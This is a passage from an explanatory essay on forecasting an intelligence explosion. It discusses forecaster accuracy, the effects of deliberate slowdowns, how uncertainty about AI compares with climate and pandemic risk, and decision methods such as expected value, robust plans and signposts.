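Recent errors have mostly been in the other direction, with AI progressing faster than forecasters expected. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that a model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median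 expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. METR published the 3.1-hour result for Mythos Preview before that survey ended.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He blames this partly on doubts that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

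Some recent forecasts of AI progress have been accurate rather than too slow. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for several benchmarks at the end of 2025 were close. On FrontierMath, for example, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The main exception was cybersecurity, where AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. This record supports earlier dates for tasks that are easy to score, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a research programme or transform an economy.

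The forecast most relevant to an intelligence explosion comes from a small pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and ten superforecasters 8 per cent, that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. This counted as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two.

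The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts barely changed theirs, which was 20.5 per cent under the same assumption. They gave a threefold acceleration better than even odds only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These forecasts are strikingly cautious about how much even very capable AI would speed up research.

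METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic can't be compared directly with these forecasts, because it covers one company, uses a capabilities index and starts from the faster pace of 2024 and 2025. Industry-wide figures allow a rough comparison. Progress on Epoch AI's index became 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, and METR estimates a further 1.4-fold increase for all developers since October 2025, which makes progress about 2.7 times as fast as before April 2024. If that pace lasted for two years, and each point on the index always represented the same proportional gain in effective compute, the industry would make as much progress in those two years as in 5.3 years at the earlier pace, just short of the six required. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that 8 per cent, and probably 20 per cent, was too low.

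### What deliberate delay would do to the dates

Nearly all these dates assume that people don't deliberately slow AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a modest attempt to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). To improve security and alignment, the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors can continue as before.

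Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could slow progress more in an explosion than it would now. If a company takes 90 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16 per cent longer. If AI had shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would more than double it. A fixed wait also sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, which would rule out a finite-time singularity if the wait applied to every improvement. But it might not apply to improvements to an existing model's tools, and one company's rule doesn't bind the others.

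A speed limit would similarly delay distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose progress is now at twice its historical pace and the pace would otherwise double every year, but governments hold it at its current level. A milestone four years away at the historical pace would arrive in two years instead of 15 months, and one 20 years away would arrive in ten years instead of three. The limit would therefore postpone AI far beyond human experts much more than it would postpone the automation of research, provided that governments can measure the pace and enforce the limit.

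Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They consider this urgent because they don't think companies are on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project had already published tentative proposals for American regulation in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. If governments act on forecasts like theirs, the predicted dates may pass without an intelligence explosion even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

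Local politics could cause a less deliberate delay. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so these votes will probably have little effect on the computing power available in 2027. They could matter much more if research automation takes until the 2030s, because AI companies would then depend on sites they have not yet started to build.

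## How this uncertainty compares with that over climate change and pandemics

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion differ by decades, so they give governments little to plan around. Governments plan for climate change and pandemics without knowing how bad either will be, but scientists know much more about how the climate and infectious diseases behave than anyone knows about fully automated AI research.

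### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for those in which they don't. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, while the founder of a company unlike any before it faces uncertainty, because there are no similar companies from which to estimate its chance of success.

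*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) deals with a harder situation, *deep uncertainty*, in which the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the world, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the possible outcomes. An intelligence explosion meets all three conditions. Experts disagree about whether the basic growth law fits AI research, those who accept it disagree about whether r is above 1, and some people would welcome an explosion while others would try to prevent it.

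### What the estimates rest on

Climate scientists can start from physics. *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024) explains that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming also adds water vapour to the air and alters the clouds, which makes the total larger and much harder to calculate. Scientists call the eventual warming from a doubling the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

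Scientists can also check climate models against the past. The newest models were on average more sensitive to carbon dioxide than other evidence supported, so Allan and colleagues used observed warming to constrain the models' projections. Even so, according to Ord, the likely range for this sensitivity stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for about 40 years before the IPCC narrowed it.

The IPCC does not estimate how likely its five emission scenarios are. In the lowest, the world will very likely be 1.0 to 1.8°C warmer at the end of this century than in the late nineteenth, and in the highest, 3.3 to 5.7°C warmer. These ranges don't overlap, so how much people decide to emit matters more than the remaining uncertainty about the physics. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel has increasingly used methods for deep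 uncertainty to report possibilities that matter to policymakers but that scientists have little confidence in.

Natural pandemics have a long historical record. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, and Ord puts the death toll of Covid-19 at more than 25 million. The record has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme events are rare but account for much of the harm. Suppose 100 outbreaks each kill at least 10,000 people, and each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll leaves a third as many outbreaks. About 11 outbreaks would then kill at least a million people, and one would kill at least 100 million. That one outbreak would probably cause at least half of all the deaths, so we would badly underestimate the danger if it were missing from our records.

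The record is more reassuring about extinction. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural dangers had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. This argument is weaker for future pandemics because air travel now spreads diseases much faster, although medicine is also far better.

There is almost no record of engineered pandemics. Covid-19 is the best-studied pandemic in history, yet Ord notes that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it escaped from a laboratory. Experts understand how diseases spread, but they have to guess how many people could build a deadlier pathogen and would want to release it.

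An intelligence explosion has no precedent, and its course depends far more on the exact returns to AI research than warming does on the exact climate sensitivity. The top of the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity is 1.6 times the bottom, so the same carbon dioxide would cause 1.6 times as much warming at the top as at the bottom. The simplest model of an intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling of algorithmic efficiency that takes six months. In that model, raising the returns by the same factor, from 0.8 to 1.28, cuts the time algorithms take to become a million times as efficient from 82 years to less than three and a half. Published estimates of the returns differ by more than a factor of 1.6.

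The technology also keeps changing. When Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on dangers to humanity's survival, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents, and he based his main scenario on an AI of that kind. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, and he thought the scenario did not directly apply to them. Developers have since turned language models into agents. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because carbon dioxide traps heat the same way it did a century ago.

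### Attempts to put the dangers on one scale

Some researchers have compared AI, climate change and disease by estimating the chance that each will cause a catastrophe. The estimates for AI are not estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion, because an explosion might turn out well and AI could cause a catastrophe without one. For example, if an explosion has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and AI causes a catastrophe in 10 per cent of futures with an explosion and 2 per cent of those without, the overall chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. The overall chance would also be 6 per cent if an explosion had only a 10 per cent chance of happening but AI caused a catastrophe in 42 per cent of futures with one and still 2 per cent of those without.

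The best-known figures are Ord's own judgements in *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, which destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent collapse or dystopia. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about similar dangers in a tournament that rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Hadshar and the institute set its results beside Ord's:

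| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | None given | None given |
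| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9% |

The AI experts in the tournament were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecasts were a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

Part of this gap could come from different views about when very capable AI will arrive, so a follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was then 1 per cent, and the experts' was 6 per cent. The scenario closest to an intelligence explosion was one in which world output rose at least 15 per cent above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Under that assumption, the medians were 1 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for experts. The two groups still disagreed about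 how dangerous AI would be when they assumed that it would transform the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds during months of argument, although the institute paid them for persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that the numbers partly reflect a general outlook. The experts were not a random sample. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many of the movement's members have worried about AI for years.

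Later results have not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Their underestimate of AI progress is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that assumed slow progress, but it is weak evidence about the chance of extinction by 2100.

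Very small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When answers vary this much, the combined estimate can depend more on the method of combining them than on the answers themselves. If nine experts say 1 in a million and the tenth says 1 in 10, the median is 1 in a million but the average is about 1 in 100.

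Ord wrote that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) reasonably objects that this margin is surprisingly narrow, and that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. His ranking of the dangers is probably more reliable than the numbers, although the superforecasters, unlike Ord, thought nuclear war more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

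In his 2024 update, Ord wrote that the existential risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. People's efforts had reduced the danger, with emissions heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered. Scientists had also largely ruled out the highest values of climate sensitivity, showing that the danger had always been smaller than they feared. A good measurement of the returns to AI research could similarly lower or raise estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion without anyone changing how they build AI.

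### How an explosion would change the other two

An intelligence explosion would also change the dangers from climate and disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can match human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen within ten years. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and better software doesn't set off a feedback loop, research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold over the decade. They give such a loop a roughly even chance, but their forecast doesn't depend on it.

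Much of this research would need physical experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth another tenfold to allow for them. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across all fields, so there could be a century of progress even if medicine stood still. This is a fair point about technology in general, but curing diseases and cleaning up the atmosphere require clinical trials, factories and power stations, so those fields could be among the slowest to benefit from AI.

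The most obvious benefit for the climate would be cheap clean energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use today. Advanced manufacturing might also produce machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. If all this happened by the 2040s, projections for 2100 that assume ordinary economic growth would be of little use.

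But very fast growth could heat the planet even without greenhouse gases, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the planet would warm by tens of degrees. People now use about 0.01 per cent as much energy as that sunlight provides, so their energy use would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach half. That would take nearly 290 years at 3 per cent growth a year, but just over 12 years if energy use doubled every year.

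The danger from pandemics comes sooner, because making a pathogen takes far less equipment than building a power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and to lower the skill needed to make a biological weapon. If AI raised the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one in ten years would rise from about 3 to 14 per cent.

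AI could also improve the defences. Developers had several Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year, when most experts had expected to wait at least two. AI might design the next vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend defences that work against many pathogens and can be in place before an outbreak, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new diseases, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air. The order in which technologies arrive matters as much as how good they are, since a cure that comes six months after a weapon may be too late.

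Conversely, a severe pandemic that closed chip factories or scattered research teams would delay an intelligence explosion, and might be one of the disasters that Chalmers counted as defeaters.

### Ways to decide without agreed probabilities

Suppose a government is choosing between doing nothing, preparing for an intelligence explosion, and banning large training runs for ten years. Preparing means inspecting laboratories, training officials and strengthening defences against disease. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for the total cost of each policy, including any damage it fails to prevent.

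| Policy | No explosion | Gradual explosion | Fast explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Prepare | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Ban | 150 | 90 | 20 |

The standard method is to choose the policy with the best *expected value*, here the lowest average cost. For each policy, the government multiplies the cost in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If the probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, doing nothing costs $58 billion on average, preparing costs $23 billion and the ban costs $106 billion.

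People can support the same policy even if they disagree about the probabilities. If a gradual explosion is impossible, preparing has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a fast explosion is between about 7 and 78 per cent. A sceptic who puts that chance at 10 per cent and an enthusiast who puts it at 70 per cent can therefore both support preparing.

Lempert and colleagues look instead for *robust* plans, which do tolerably well across a very wide range of futures. Analysts use computers to test each plan against many possible futures and find out where it fails. In this example, they could compare each policy with the best one for each future. Doing nothing could cost up to $180 billion more than the best policy and the ban up to $150 billion more, but preparing never costs more than $40 billion extra. By this measure, which doesn't require any probabilities, preparing is again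 the best choice.

This method's weakness is that someone still has to decide which futures to include. If a fast explosion could cost $1,000 billion despite the preparations, preparing would be $980 billion worse than the ban in that future, and the method would select the ban. Leaving that future out because it seems far-fetched amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

A plan can also change as evidence comes in. The government could prepare now and pass a ban that takes effect only if a *signpost*, a measurement agreed in advance, reaches a certain level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating an intelligence explosion as having started once AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. An agreed signpost also makes it harder for people to get used to a series of small advances without deciding that something serious is happening.

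Signposts work well when events move slowly. Sea level rose by 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018, so a city that plans to raise its flood wall after another 10 centimetres has about 27 years at that rate. There may be much less warning with AI. If the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does with only high-level supervision keeps rising in a straight line at its recent pace, it will go from 50 to 100 per cent in ten months. If it follows an S-curve, it will go from 50 to 99 per cent in about six and a half months. Governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty, so they would have to agree on the response before AI reached the signpost.

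They would also need a measurement they could trust. Anthropic's public risk report in August made the company's acceleration seem smaller than the private version did, and a company that would lose money under a ban should not be the only one measuring it.

### When the probabilities are guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. They point out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion, even though nobody can rule one out. Unlike climate scientists, people who forecast extinction from AI have neither well-tested physics nor a record of past cases to correct their guesses.

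Calculating expected value can magnify the effect of a bad guess. If someone claims a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a thousand trillion future lives, its expected value is a million lives, and almost any expense seems justified. Comparing speculative dangers causes another problem. Suppose there are ten, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and experts overestimate or underestimate each one tenfold at random. The top-ranked danger will almost certainly have an estimate of 1 in 1,000, ten times too high, and will attract the most money.

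High estimates of risk may not strengthen the case for action. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that they tend to weaken it. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction in every century. Halving this century's risk then adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive later centuries, and the two effects cancel. The case for action becomes much stronger if the danger is temporary, so people who give high estimates and think the case for action is overwhelming need to explain why the risk would later fall.

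These are good objections to basing policy on a precise probability of extinction, but they are weaker against preparing for an intelligence explosion, because serious estimates of its probability are not tiny. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent once AI can do all AI research, and even a fifth of that would be enough to justify having a plan. Thorstad can reasonably ask for strong evidence before he believes in an explosion, but preparing for one doesn't require believing it will happen, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that waiting for clear signs of an explosion would leave it too late to prepare.

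A government that does nothing because the probabilities are unreliable also makes the same choice as one that is confident no explosion will happen. Many preparations would be worthwhile even without an explosion, since better defences against disease would help in a natural pandemic and officials who understand AI would still be useful. The unreliability of the probabilities is a much stronger objection to the ten-year ban. In the example, the ban would cost $140 billion more than preparing if no explosion happened, and nobody yet has good enough evidence that a fast explosion is likely enough to justify it.
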